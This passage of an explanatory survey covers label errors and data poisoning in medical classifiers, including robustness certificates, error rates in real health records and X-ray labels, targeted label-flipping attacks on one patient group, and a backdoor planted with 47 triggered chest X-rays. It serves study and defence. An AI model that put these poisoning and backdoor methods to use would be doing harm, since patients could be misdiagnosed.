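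The method sometimes fails to prove that a stable result is stable, usually because the tree could divide the records in several ways. Drews and colleagues give a case with nine records, one of which may be false, where the tree might divide the patients at 3 or at 4. For a patient with a measurement of 4, the two divisions lead to different groups of five records. The simpler version of Antidote merges both groups into one description, which covers all nine records with up to five missing and so allows almost any prediction. A second version keeps the groups separate, which proves more results but takes longer. In one test on 100 images of handwritten digits, it proved 52 results in an average of 32 seconds, while the simpler version proved 15 in 0.7 seconds.

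Two of the five datasets in the study concern breast tumours.

| | Mammographic Masses | Wisconsin Diagnostic Breast Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | 664 | 456 |
| Test records | 166 | 113 |
| Measurements per record | 5 | 30 |
| Accuracy with one question | 80.7% | 91.2% |
| Best accuracy | 83.1% (depth 2) | 94.7% (depth 4) |
| Average time at 0.5% contamination, depth 3 | 0.2 seconds | 26 seconds |

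Half a percent is only two or three records in datasets of this size. But three suspect records among 664 allow about 49 million different training sets, so 0.2 seconds is fast. The breast cancer data took longer despite having fewer records, probably because 30 measurements allow many more possible questions in the tree.

A larger test used 13,007 images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7. With trees of depth 2, Antidote proved 38 of 100 predictions stable against 64 planted images, about 0.5 percent of the training set. Each proof covered more than 10¹⁷⁴ possible training sets and took about 800 seconds on average. One image of a 7 kept its label against up to 192 planted images.

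A stable prediction can still be wrong. The best tree for the mammography data misclassified 28 of the 166 test records, and Antidote could prove some of those errors stable. The proof also covers only added records. When a radiologist misses a tumour, the record belongs in the dataset but has the wrong label, so the proper comparison is with the same dataset after the label is corrected, which Antidote doesn't check. Its proof is therefore more useful to a hospital worried about planted records than to one worried about missed diagnoses.

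### Wrong labels in linear classifiers

Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) study altered labels in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*. A linear classifier multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and chooses a class by whether the total is above or below zero. Gupta and colleagues look for the fewest training labels that someone must change before some linear classifier can fit every label and give a chosen patient the opposite result. They prove that finding this number is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large dataset. Their tool, RobustRange, therefore computes lower and upper bounds on it.

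For the lower bound, RobustRange divides the training set into small parts, finds the exact minimum for each part and adds these minimums. The total can't exceed the true minimum for the whole dataset, because any set of changes that works for the whole dataset must also work within each part. For the upper bound, the tool finds a classifier that gives the opposite result and counts the training labels that disagree with it.

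None of the 15 datasets in the study is medical. They include census incomes, loan applications, essays and handwritten digits. In the most striking case, changing two labels in a training set of 1,404 images could make a classifier read a 0 as a 4. The average upper bound on the share of training labels that must be changed to alter one result ranged from about 1 percent for digits to about 31 percent for loans.

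The bounds are often far apart. For the census data, with 80,136 training records, the upper bound averaged 2,542 labels, but the lower bound was zero for most people and above 500 for only 5 percent. An upper bound also doesn't guarantee a successful attack, since ordinary training may produce a different classifier from the one RobustRange found. When the experimenters changed the labels and retrained, they got the intended result in about a third of the census cases, compared with more than 90 percent on eight other datasets.

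The definition is also a problem for messy data because it requires a classifier that fits every label. In many datasets, no straight boundary separates the classes even before anyone alters a label, so the count includes labels that any linear classifier would get wrong anyway. Ordinary training tolerates such errors, so a real prediction may reverse after far fewer changes. On a set of texts labelled by sentiment, RobustRange's upper bound averaged 1,758 labels, while IP-Relabel, an older method that requires knowledge of how the model learns, needed about 67 on average. Tumour data could well have the same problem, since the best tree for the mammography records was right only 83 percent of the time. Even the lower bound therefore doesn't guarantee how many label changes a classifier trained in the usual way can withstand.

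Gupta and colleagues suggest a more practical use, in which someone who disputes a decision could ask which few labels it may depend on and check whether they are correct. For a tumour classifier, a pathologist might re-examine two or three old slides instead of the whole archive.

### Fifty models and a vote

*Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, 2024) shows that voting can fail to protect a random forest against a better attack than the one that lowered accuracy by only 2.15 percent. The attack program, Timber, looks for the labels that do the most harm when flipped. On a public breast cancer dataset, flipping labels in 10 percent of the training records lowered a forest's F1 score from 0.97 to 0.72. This score combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. The trees in this forest all learned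 from the same records, so a single wrong label could affect every tree.

A certificate by partition prevents this by giving each model its own share of the data. One such scheme is deep partition aggregation, which Levine and Feizi published in 2020 and which Gupta and colleagues list among the methods that guarantee robust predictions. A fixed rule assigns each training record to one of, say, 50 parts. The developer trains a separate model on each part, and the class with the most votes becomes the prediction. The rule must depend only on the record itself, because if it used the record's position in the file, one extra record at the top could shift all the others into different parts.

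Suppose that 31 of the 50 models call a tumour malignant and 19 call it benign. One planted record lands in one part and can change only one model, hence one vote. Each changed vote takes one from the majority and gives one to the minority, so the lead of 12 shrinks by two:

| Votes changed | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 19 |
| 1 | 30 | 20 |
| 5 | 26 | 24 |
| 6 | 25 | 25 |

Six changed votes make a tie, so five planted records cannot change the result. This holds for any five records, however they are designed, and for any kind of model. The limit of five is for the worst case, in which each record lands in a different part and reverses a "malignant" vote there.

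Wrong labels count in the same way if the rule that assigns records to parts ignores the label. The result above then also holds with five missed diagnoses in the training data. If someone also rewrites a record's measurements, the record may move to another part and affect two models. Three such records could change six votes, so the certificate covers only two rewritten records.

The certificate gives the number of planted records that a result is guaranteed to withstand, and this number doesn't grow with the dataset. Even a 50 to 0 vote is guaranteed to withstand at most 24. A hospital that wants protection against more has to divide its data into more parts.

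### What the guarantee costs

Splitting the training data into more parts leaves less data for each model. If the 456 training records in the Wisconsin breast cancer data were split 50 ways, each model would have about nine tumours, each described by 30 measurements. This is less of a problem with large archives, but rare tumours remain a problem at any size. If an archive has 12 examples of a rare type, at least 38 of the 50 models are trained without any, and those 38 can outvote the rest.

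Bagging trains each model on a sample of the data. These samples can be larger than the parts of a partition if they overlap, but the overlap weakens the guarantee. Calzavara and colleagues tested a version with 5 to 40 models, each trained on 2.5 to 20 percent of the records. With 40 models, each record is used to train one model on average if the samples are 2.5 percent, as in a partition, and about eight if they are 20 percent. If every record is used in exactly eight models and all 40 agree, three planted records could affect 24 models, more than the 20 needed for a tie. The simple vote count therefore certifies the result against only two planted records, compared with 19 for a true partition into 40 parts.

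In practice, bagging brought the F1 score on the breast cancer data back from 0.72 to 0.97. But those data are unusually easy to classify, since a tree with a single question already scores 0.95. On data about wine quality, Timber lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.58, and bagging raised it only to 0.80. The experimenters had also chosen the settings that worked best for the defence. They tested another defence that changes a record's label when most similar records have a different one. It restored the breast cancer score to 0.94 but, like TRIM, could treat an unusual patient's record as an error.

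Certificates are smallest for patients whose diagnosis is in doubt. If the vote is 26 to 24, a single planted record can produce a tie, so the result has no certificate. The close vote may still be a useful warning to hospital staff. Clear cases get the largest certificates, although a doctor might have diagnosed them without a model.

Splitting the training data among several models doesn't protect against errors that appear in every part. If radiologists missed the same kind of faint tumour in 500 of an archive's 10,000 mammograms, each of 50 models would receive about ten of these errors, and every model could learn that such tumours are healthy tissue. The models may then unanimously classify the next patient's faint tumour as benign, with a certificate that 24 corrupted records could not have changed the result. The certificate is mathematically correct, but it covers far fewer errors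 than the 500 in the archive.

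## Intensive care and cancer models trained on some wrong diagnoses

Missed tumours in an archive are label noise, and a hospital usually can't tell which images they affect. Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise*, examined what this uncertainty means for individual patients. They took five clinical datasets, treated the existing labels as correct and flipped some at random, so they knew which labels were wrong.

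Four of the datasets cover intensive care patients, and two of those contain only patients with cardiogenic shock, in which the heart can't pump enough blood. The fifth comes from an American registry of lung cancer patients. The smallest dataset has 3,456 records and the largest has 62,916. Every label records whether a patient died, either in intensive care or from any cause within five years of a lung cancer diagnosis, for example. The researchers often write about misdiagnosis instead, but the mathematics is the same for labels that record a diagnosis.

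The researchers changed 5, 20 or 40 percent of the positive labels to negative and left the negative labels alone, which imitates missed cases. At each noise level they trained a neural network and a logistic regression model, each once ignoring the noise and once correcting for it, for a total of 12 models per dataset. All the models for a given dataset and noise level shared one random set of flips, so the experiment doesn't show how much the results would change with a different set.

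### Regret and overreliance

Let y be a patient's true label, ỹ the recorded label and f(x) the model's prediction from the patient's measurements x. The prediction is wrong if f(x) differs from y. Someone who has only the records can't check that, and can only see whether f(x) differs from ỹ. Nagaraj and colleagues define regret by comparing the two:

regret = 1 if exactly one of "f(x) ≠ ỹ" and "f(x) ≠ y" is true, otherwise 0

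A dataset's regret is the average regret across its patients. Overreliance is the more dangerous kind of regret, in which a prediction looks right but is wrong. It occurs when an ill patient is recorded as "healthy" and the model also predicts "healthy".

With only two possible labels, a wrong prediction looks right, or a right one looks wrong, exactly when the recorded label is wrong, whatever the model predicts. Average regret therefore equals the share of wrong labels in the data. Nagaraj and colleagues prove a version of this as a theorem and report that their experiments confirm it, but for a model that ignores the noise it follows directly from the definition. No training method can lower average regret without changing the labels.

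### Who is susceptible

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 patients are ill and that 5 percent of the ill, 25 people, are wrongly labeled "healthy" in their records. Together with the 500 who really are healthy, 525 patients have a "healthy" label. Based on the labels alone, each of the 525 has a 4.8 percent chance (25/525) of being ill. The 475 "ill" labels are all correct, because only ill patients could be mislabeled.

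Susceptibility is the share of patients whose label has any chance at all of being wrong. If π is the share of patients who are ill and p is the share of ill patients with a wrong label, then

susceptibility = 1 − π + πp

regret = πp

chance that a "healthy" label is wrong = πp / (1 − π + πp)

In the example, susceptibility is 52.5 percent and regret is 2.5 percent. The experiments gave nearly the same figures. With 5 percent of positive labels flipped, 52.2 to 52.7 percent of patients in each of the five datasets were susceptible, and regret was 2.2 to 3.0 percent.

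These figures imply that about half of the labels in each dataset were positive. Deaths were much rarer in two of the original patient groups, at 12.8 percent in the general intensive care data and 16.9 percent in the lung cancer data, so the researchers probably balanced the classes before training. If 12.8 percent of patients die and 5 percent of those deaths are labeled "survived," susceptibility rises to 87.8 percent, regret falls to 0.64 percent, and about 0.7 percent of "survived" labels are wrong.

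The term "susceptible" therefore overstates the harm. Nagaraj and colleagues describe these patients as subject to a "lottery of mistakes" and warn that a small misdiagnosis rate can compromise half of all diagnoses. But if only one of the 500 ill patients had a wrong label, susceptibility would still be 50.1 percent. A wrong label also doesn't always produce a wrong prediction. On the larger shock dataset at 5 percent noise, logistic regression made wrong predictions for 20.8 percent of patients, mostly for reasons unrelated to the flipped labels, and only 0.8 percent of the predictions that looked right were wrong. Susceptibility is more useful to a doctor who wants to rule out a serious disease, since it counts every patient for whom the record can't rule the disease out with certainty.

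### Repairing the average

Noise-corrected training changes the loss so that, on average over the possible label errors, it equals the loss the true labels would have given. Nagaraj and colleagues used a method of this kind that Natarajan and colleagues published in 2013. When only positive labels can be wrong, the corrected loss for a patient labelled "ill" is

(loss for "ill" − p × loss for "healthy") / (1 − p)

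and the loss for a patient labelled "healthy" stays as it was.

If ten similar patients are all ill and p is 40 percent, six have the right label and four are labeled "healthy". Each of the six contributes 1.67 times the "ill" loss minus 0.67 times the "healthy" loss, for a total of ten "ill" losses minus four "healthy" losses. The four wrong records add four "healthy" losses, which cancel the four subtracted, leaving ten "ill" losses, the same total as if every label were right.

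The calculation uses only the error rate, so it can't identify which patients have the wrong label. It would give the same total if a different four of the ten were mislabeled. Guessing patient by patient doesn't identify them either. In the earlier example, each "healthy" label is 95.2 percent likely to be right, so the best guess is that each of the 525 labels is correct, which misses all 25 errors.

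The correction worked well on the larger shock dataset, which has 15,254 records. Error here is the share of training patients for whom the prediction differed from the true label.

| Positive labels flipped | 5% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility | 52.5% | 60.2% | 69.8% |
| Regret | 2.5% | 10.2% | 19.8% |
| Logistic regression error, noise ignored | 20.8% | 25.0% | 34.9% |
| Logistic regression error, corrected | 20.2% | 20.3% | 20.1% |
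| Neural network error, noise ignored | 15.6% | 18.8% | 32.7% |
| Neural network error, corrected | 15.9% | 16.8% | 22.1% |

At 40 percent noise, correction reduced logistic regression's error from 34.9 percent to 20.1 percent, about the same as at 5 percent noise. Neural networks improved less, and at low noise the correction sometimes made them slightly worse.

Regret stayed at 19.8 percent even though the correction had a real benefit. Of every 1,000 patients, 198 had a wrong label. The published error rates imply that the uncorrected model repeated the wrong label for about 137 of them and the corrected model for only 37. The corrected model's predictions for the other 161 were correct but looked wrong when compared with the record.

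The corrected model disagreed with the recorded label for 325 patients in 1,000. The model was right in 161 of these cases and the record in the other 164. Even with the correction, a doctor who knew only that the two disagreed would have roughly even odds of choosing the right one.

On this dataset, the study reports overreliance of 18.8 percent without correction and 5.5 percent with correction. Its formula for overreliance divides by all patients, but the percentages fit the other results only if they are shares of the predictions that looked right. For lung cancer at 40 percent noise, the reported overreliance of 23.4 percent is higher than the regret of 19.7 percent, which would be impossible if both were shares of all patients.

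### Dropping records and withholding predictions

To find the doubtful patients, Nagaraj and colleagues propose a score called ambiguity. A program computes it as follows:

1. Work out the chance that each label is wrong. In the example this is 4.8 percent for "healthy" labels and zero for "ill" ones.
2. Flip labels at random according to those chances, and start again if the rate of flips is more than 10 percent above or below what the noise model predicts.
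3. Train a model on the new labels.
4. Repeat until there are m models, each with its own plausible version of the data.

ambiguity = (number of models whose prediction differs from the patient's label in that version) / m

For a typical healthy patient, nearly every model predicts "healthy", so a mismatch arises only when step 2 flips the label, and the ambiguity is about 5 percent. For a patient labeled "healthy" whose measurements resemble those of ill patients, nearly every model predicts "ill" while the label usually stays "healthy", so the ambiguity is about 95 percent. That patient may be one of the 25 errors or a healthy person with unusual measurements. TRIM had the same difficulty with unusual warfarin patients.

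One use of the score is to remove doubtful records before training the final model. With 40 percent of positive labels flipped in the larger shock dataset, dropping the most ambiguous 20 percent of training records gave a test error 14.9 percent lower than dropping records by the model's own predicted probabilities. A second use is abstention, or withholding the model's prediction and leaving the decision to a doctor. At 20 percent noise, abstaining on the most ambiguous 40 percent of patients gave 6.6 percent lower error and 5.9 percent lower regret among the rest than abstaining by predicted probabilities. Doctors would then have to judge 400 of every 1,000 patients without the model.

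Abstaining by ambiguity also requires a label for the new patient, even if it is cheap and unreliable, because the score compares predictions with labels. A preliminary test result might serve as the label for a diagnosis, but there is no label for a death that hasn't happened yet. Nagaraj and colleagues also describe a version that needs no label and measures how often the m models disagree with the model in use. They tested it on 992 laboratory experiments on DNA but not on patients. Skipping a fifth of the candidate experiments raised the share that succeeded by 10.7 percent.

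Wrong labels can make a system abstain so often that it is almost useless. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a system that uses labelled, non-medical questions to decide when a language model is reliable enough to answer. After the experimenters flipped 10 percent of those labels, the system made no more errors than before, but the share of questions answered fell from 84.9 to 8.5 percent.

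Both remedies depend on a correct model of the noise, meaning how often labels are wrong and for whom. The researchers created the noise in their experiments themselves, so they knew its rate and that it affected only positive labels. When the rate is uncertain, they suggest assuming a higher one or allowing a wider range of flips in step 2.

### How often health records are wrong

Error rates in real diagnosis codes vary widely. Campbell, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions*, reviewed 280 studies that compared diagnosis codes with a better source, usually the patient's chart. In the middle half of the results, codes captured between 44.0 and 91.4 percent of true cases. They missed 8.6 percent of cases at the upper end of that range and 56 percent at the lower end, so the 5 percent noise in the experiments is optimistic and 40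 percent is not extreme. Codes also produce false positives, which the experiments did not include. In the middle half of the results, 59.4 to 91.1 percent of patients with a code had the condition.

In diagnosis codes for heart attacks and related emergencies, false positives are a larger problem than missed cases. Amponsah, Bunney and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Acute Coronary Syndrome ICD Codes as Training Labels for Clinical AI*, compared the codes with the treating team's documented diagnosis in 619,599 emergency visits. They disagreed in only 0.31 percent of visits, and the codes missed 5.6 percent of cases. But 27.6 percent of the positive labels were wrong, mostly because doctors had suspected the condition and later ruled it out. Amponsah and colleagues consider the codes good enough for screening, where missing a case is worse than a false alarm.

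Developers can add further errors when they turn diagnosis codes into labels. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies for Multimodal Chest X-Ray* (2026) reconstructs the rule used to make eight published disease labels from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of American hospital records. The rule searched the titles of diagnosis codes for keywords. For "lung cancer" it accepted a malignant tumour anywhere in the body, so only 14.4 percent of the patients labelled positive had a cancer that began in the lung or bronchus. The most common match for "fracture" was a code for osteoporosis without a current fracture. According to *From Documents to Spans* (2026), many MIMIC-IV codes also have no support in the text available to models, because hospital coders used the full chart but the public release has only discharge summaries.

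Deaths are easier to establish than diagnoses, but hospital data still omit many of them. *Investigating Primary Care Indications* compares a hospital dataset with the Massachusetts death registry for 3,638 patients who had died. The hospital dataset had no record of the death for 25.6 percent of patients with a primary care doctor and 42.9 percent of those without one. Deaths in intensive care are presumably much harder to miss because staff are present.

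### Errors that depend on the patient

Nagaraj and colleagues gave every positive label in a dataset the same chance of being wrong. Their framework allows other patterns, but the developer has to know the pattern, which could be hard for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Thomas-Rüddel, Rose and colleagues (2025), in *Think sepsis, write sepsis, code sepsis*, reviewed 10,334 charts from ten German hospitals and found 1,310 cases of severe sepsis, of which only 30.7 percent had the correct code. That is a noise rate of about 69 percent, while Nagaraj and colleagues assume a rate below 50 percent for every patient.

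The missing codes were also concentrated in milder cases. Septic shock occurred in 69.6 percent of coded patients and 40.9 percent of uncoded ones. Pneumonia was more common among uncoded patients. When the chart didn't mention sepsis by name, only 5.5 percent of cases got the code.

A single noise rate gives the wrong correction for such data. Suppose that codes miss 20 percent of severe cases and 60 percent of mild ones, and a developer applies a correction for the average miss rate, 40 percent, to all patients. Among ten mild cases, the four with a code contribute 6.7 "ill" losses minus 2.7 "healthy" losses, and the six without a code add six "healthy" losses. The total is 6.7 "ill" and 3.3 "healthy" losses, so a third of the weight still trains the model to label mild sepsis as healthy. Severe cases, in contrast, get too much weight.

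Two studies measured how real label errors affect a model, and their results seem to conflict. *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records* (Germaine, O'Higgins and colleagues, 2025) studied gestational diabetes, which develops during pregnancy, at a Dublin maternity hospital. The diabetes team's list contained 3,952 cases. The general records missed 564 of them (14.3 percent) and included 771 others that the team had not confirmed. The researchers trained one logistic regression model on the general records and another only on records that agreed with the team's list. Both models had an AUC (C-statistic) of 0.817.

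Wrong labels in the test data lowered measured performance more. When Germaine and colleagues tested the model trained on confirmed labels against the general records, its average precision (how well the highest-risk predictions pick out true cases) fell from 0.450 to 0.395. The model was the same in both tests, so a hospital that relied on its own records would have underestimated its performance.

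However, the test on confirmed labels left out every woman whose two records disagreed. Wrong labels seem most likely to affect predictions for these women, and the AUC of 0.817 does not measure how well the model performs on them.

Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, studied missing diagnoses directly using UK Biobank, a research project that tested every participant's blood on joining, whether or not a doctor had seen a reason to. Among the 186,449 people studied, the condition was missing from the records of 19 percent of those with blood sugar in the diabetic range, 32 percent of those with poor kidney function and 62 percent of those with anaemia. However, a single blood test does not establish a diagnosis, and some of these values later returned to normal.

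The researchers then trained models to choose which people without a diagnosis doctors should test, one set on recorded diagnoses and the other on the blood tests. When doctors could test the 10 percent of people with the highest scores, the models trained on recorded diagnoses found 26 percent fewer people with diabetic values, 23 percent fewer with poor kidney function and 29 percent fewer with anaemia than the models trained on blood tests. For diabetes, the entire shortfall was among non-white participants. The model trained on diagnoses found 32 percent of the undiagnosed cases in this group and the model trained on blood tests found 89 percent, but the latter selected 74 percent of all non-white participants without a diagnosis for testing.

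Waiting for later diagnoses doesn't solve the problem. Of four models tested on anaemia, the one that best predicted who would be diagnosed within five years was the worst at finding people who already had anaemia when they joined the study, because it had learned whom doctors tend to diagnose.

### Training methods tested on health records

Most methods for handling label noise are still tested only on artificial noise. *Dynamical Label Augmentation and Calibration for Noisy Electronic Health Records* (Li, Luo and Aickelin, 2025) describes a method that sorts training records by how badly the model fits them. It uses the labels that fit well as they are, blends doubtful labels with the model's own predictions and ignores the labels that fit worst. With 10 to 50 percent of labels flipped, it scored about 2 percent better than competing methods on two sets of hospital records at almost every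 noise level. At some of these levels, three competing methods predicted the same outcome for every patient in one dataset and still got an F1 score of 0.86, because most patients had that outcome.

Another approach treats a missing code as unknown instead of negative. Vogel and Cordier (2025), in *Positive and unlabeled learning from hospital administrative data*, used treatment costs to look for uncoded sepsis in Swiss hospitals and report that one of their models found it effectively. They assumed that whether a case gets a code is unrelated to its costs. The German data cast doubt on this, since coded patients there more often needed intensive care, ventilation and kidney support, all of which are expensive.

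Some methods try to model the reasons for missing diagnoses. About 30 percent of people in England with type 2 diabetes or high blood pressure have no diagnosis, according to *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026). The paper's method treats the stage of the disease as hidden and estimates it partly from how ill people are when doctors diagnose them. If one group is usually sicker when diagnosed, doctors are probably testing its members too late.

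A second opinion can also help. If two observers each make independent errors in 10 percent of cases, they are both wrong in 1.2 percent of the cases where they agree. *Ensemble‐based label adjudication (EBLA)* describes a method that trains a model only on cases where the observers agree, then uses it to settle the cases where they disagree. The method was more accurate than Cleanlab, a program that flags suspicious labels, by 0.9 percentage points at low noise and 3.5 points at high noise. Agreement is weaker evidence when doctors miss the same faint signs, because their errors are then not independent.

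Checking labels by hand takes a lot of expert time. *Sepsis in silico* describes a study in which an 18-member panel labelled 375 emergency visits, with two experts assessing all the data for each visit. But a developer may not need to check everyone. Jeong and colleagues tested a correction that used an estimate of each person's chance of having a recorded diagnosis. They compared it with training directly on blood tests from a random 10 percent of the training participants, roughly 15,000 people. Training on the blood tests worked as well as the correction for diabetes and kidney function, and better for anaemia.

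## Chest X-ray models with wrong labels and planted images

Radiologists have already written a report on nearly every chest X-ray in a hospital's archive, so the cheapest way to label the images is to extract labels from the reports with software. Most large public collections got their labels this way. CheXpert holds 224,316 images from Stanford, MIMIC-CXR holds 377,110 from a hospital in Boston, and ChestX-ray14 holds 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). These three and a Spanish collection, PadChest, underlie most recent research on AI for chest X-rays, according to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025).

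### From report to label

The program that labelled CheXpert, and later MIMIC-CXR, applies hand-written rules to each report. It labels every finding "positive", "negative", "uncertain" or, if the report doesn't mention it, "blank". It can get negations wrong. In one MIMIC-CXR report the radiologist wrote "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", and the program labelled the X-ray as pneumonia. Doubtful wording is also a problem, because a phrase like "cannot exclude effusion" neither confirms the finding nor rules it out. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, which trained networks on about 269,000 images from the two collections, counted every uncertain finding as negative.

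Rafferty and Rajan showed two radiologists 120 images from each collection, 20 for each of six labels, and asked whether each image's label was right. The table gives the share of labels that each radiologist judged right.

| Label | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | 85%, 80% | 85%, 75% |
| Enlarged heart | 80%, 95% | 50%, 65% |
| Fluid around the lungs | 55%, 70% | 70%, 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45%, 40% | 35%, 15% |
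| Collapsed lung | 30%, 40% | 20%, 40% |
| Lung cancer | 15%, 30% | 30%, 40% |

Each percentage is based on only 20 images. Overall agreement was 49 to 59 percent, but that range doesn't apply to the full collections because the six labels are not equally common there. The radiologists also contradicted each other on about a fifth of the images, so some labels have no clear right answer. Still, the software seems to have caused most of the errors. At least one radiologist rejected the label of 70 CheXpert images, and the original report supported the radiologist for 64 of them.

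Software that read every report perfectly would still produce some wrong labels, because a report doesn't list everything the image shows. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) compared two sets of labels for 500 CheXpert studies. One radiologist labelled the summaries of the reports, and a panel of five labelled the images without seeing the reports. The average F1 score between the two sets was only 0.47 to 0.56, depending on how one counts uncertain mentions. The panel saw an enlarged heart in 151 studies, and the label from the report was negative in 101 of them. Intensive care patients have repeated X-rays, and doctors often don't mention an enlarged heart unless it has changed.

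The report is sometimes a better source than the image alone, because its author may have compared the image with an earlier X-ray. The report may then mention "decreased" fluid in the lungs where a radiologist who sees only the new image finds nothing. Jain and colleagues trained a language model to predict, from the report, what an image-reading program would find in the X-ray. Measured against the panel's labels, its average F1 was 0.14 higher than that of the CheXpert rules. *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies* describes a newer labeller built on a large language model, which may handle negations better but can't recover findings the radiologist left out of the report.

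The NIH labels allow a larger comparison because radiologists later reread about 30,000 of the images for a contest run by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues, 2022) compared the old and new labels for 26,684 images. The NIH software had labelled 808 of these "pneumonia", but the radiologists saw no pneumonia-like opacity (a cloudy patch in the lung) in 441 of them (55 percent). They did see one in 556 (8 percent) of the 6,669 images labelled "no finding".

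### How much random error a network tolerates

Deep networks can learn from data with far more wrong labels than right ones if the errors are random. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), a network trained with 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one recognised over 90 percent of handwritten digits. At a ratio of ten to one, a network correctly classified over 85 percent of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

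A network can learn from mostly wrong labels if the correct label is still the most common one. Suppose that, of 101 images of the digit 7, one is labelled correctly and 100 are labelled at random. About ten of the random labels will be "7" by chance, which makes about 11 correct labels, while each of the other nine digits gets about ten. With enough images, a network can learn from this small difference. A yes-or-no diagnosis tolerates fewer errors because every wrong label gives the same wrong answer, but the correct label is still the most common as long as fewer than half of the labels on similar images are wrong.

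Medical datasets are often much smaller, and the results are mixed. *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems* (2024), a review, cites an experiment in which randomly flipping 2 percent of labels significantly affected accuracy on chest X-rays, and another in which flipping 10 percent greatly increased a network's errors on new data. *Robustness study of noisy annotation in deep learning based medical image segmentation* (2020) found that networks that outline structures in medical images were more tolerant. Their performance tended to decline as the share of faulty training cases rose, but the difference from clean training was not significant at 10 or 20 percent. In *Epoch-wise label attacks for robustness against label noise* (Gündel and Maier, 2019), the AUC of a network for detecting tuberculosis on chest X-rays fell from 0.924 with the original labels to 0.809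 with 30 percent of them wrong.

Learning from unlabelled images first can also make a network less sensitive to wrong labels. Bernhardt and colleagues trained networks on 5,000 small photographs, with all labels correct or with 30 percent wrong. The errors lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 73.6 to 64.1 percent. A network that had first learned general visual patterns from unlabelled images fell only from 80.7 to 78.7 percent, probably because it could already tell the patterns apart and needed the labels mainly to name them. The error rate at which accuracy starts to fall therefore varies.

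### Errors concentrated in some patients

Errors in real archives are rarely spread evenly. Bernhardt and colleagues used the NIH and RSNA labels to build NoisyCXR, a test dataset in which 12.6 percent of the labels are wrong. By their counts, 34 percent of the images with an opacity are mislabeled, compared with 6 percent of those without one. The NIH software produced 2,098 of the 3,352 errors. The researchers added the rest at random to images whose NIH labels were too vague to translate into a yes or no.

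Errors may also be concentrated in one hospital, and a network can often identify which hospital an X-ray came from. Rafferty and Rajan trained a network to identify which of the four public collections an X-ray came from, and it was almost always right (F1 score 0.993). A network with this ability could learn one hospital's labelling mistakes and repeat them only for that hospital's patients.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) trained networks on about 18,500 of the RSNA images with deliberate errors in one group of patients, chosen by sex, age or both. They changed between 5 and 100 percent of that group's pneumonia labels to "no finding" and left all other labels and the test data unchanged. The networks missed more pneumonias in the targeted group, but their overall performance did not change significantly.

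Patients under 20 were the most vulnerable age group and accounted for only 6 percent of the training images. If pneumonia was as common among them as in the whole dataset, about 240 of their images were labeled positive, and an attacker could flip all of those labels by corrupting 1.3 percent of the training labels. The same 240 errors spread across all ages would do far less harm, because correct labels on similar patients would outnumber them in every age group.

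Even comparing age groups could fail to reveal this attack. With half of the young patients' pneumonia labels flipped, the network missed a slightly smaller share of pneumonias in this group than overall. With three quarters flipped, it missed a slightly larger share. Neither difference was significant, although the network missed a significantly larger share of young patients' pneumonias than before the attack. The group's AUC did not change significantly, presumably because the flipped labels lowered all young patients' scores together. This would push many ill patients below the threshold for a diagnosis but preserve the patients' ranking, which is all that AUC measures.

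When Kulkarni and colleagues targeted men or women, the bias also appeared on images from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, so it was not limited to the hospital that supplied the training data. Which sex was more vulnerable depended on the network's design, but patients under 20 were the most vulnerable age group in all three designs tested.

One possible defence is to remove the information that lets a model treat the groups differently. *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025) tests this on models that predict lung cancer from a numerical summary of each CT scan. As the experimenters flipped more of the labels for one sex, a measure of unfairness between the sexes rose almost to 1. With summaries processed to hide the patient's sex, it never exceeded 0.046. The predictions could still be wrong, however, because the flipped labels may now affect men and women alike.

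### Planting a backdoor with 47 images

A backdoor harms only patients whose image contains the trigger, while the flipped labels harmed a whole age group or sex. Tamang (*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, 2026) planted backdoors in a network trained on 4,708 small chest X-rays from PneumoniaMNIST, a public set with the labels "pneumonia" and "normal". The planted images were pneumonia X-rays with the trigger and the label "normal". The attack succeeds if the trained network classifies a new pneumonia X-ray as normal when the trigger is present. Tamang ran the same test on CIFAR-10, with five training runs at each contamination rate.

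| Training data | Planted images | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, clean | 0 | 2.9% | 86.6% |
| X-rays, 1% planted | 47 | 98.9% | 86.9% |
| X-rays, 5% planted | 235 | 99.9% | 86.2% |
| X-rays, 10% planted | 471 | 100% | 75.6% |
| Photographs, clean | 0 | 3.9% | 77.9% |
| Photographs, 1% planted | 500 | 91.7% | 76.8% |
| Photographs, 10% planted | 5,000 | 97.2% | 76.2% |

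With 47 planted images, the backdoor worked almost every time, and a test on clean images would have shown nothing wrong. The lower accuracy at 10 percent comes largely from one run that, for unknown reasons, reached only 46.8 percent.

Forty-seven is fewer than the 100 to 500 planted samples that Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues consider enough, regardless of dataset size, in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026). Tamang's results can't show whether the number or the proportion of planted images matters, because the larger dataset had more planted images at every proportion tested. The X-rays were also only 28 by 28 pixels, so a hospital's full-size images could require a quite different number.

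### Finding the planted images

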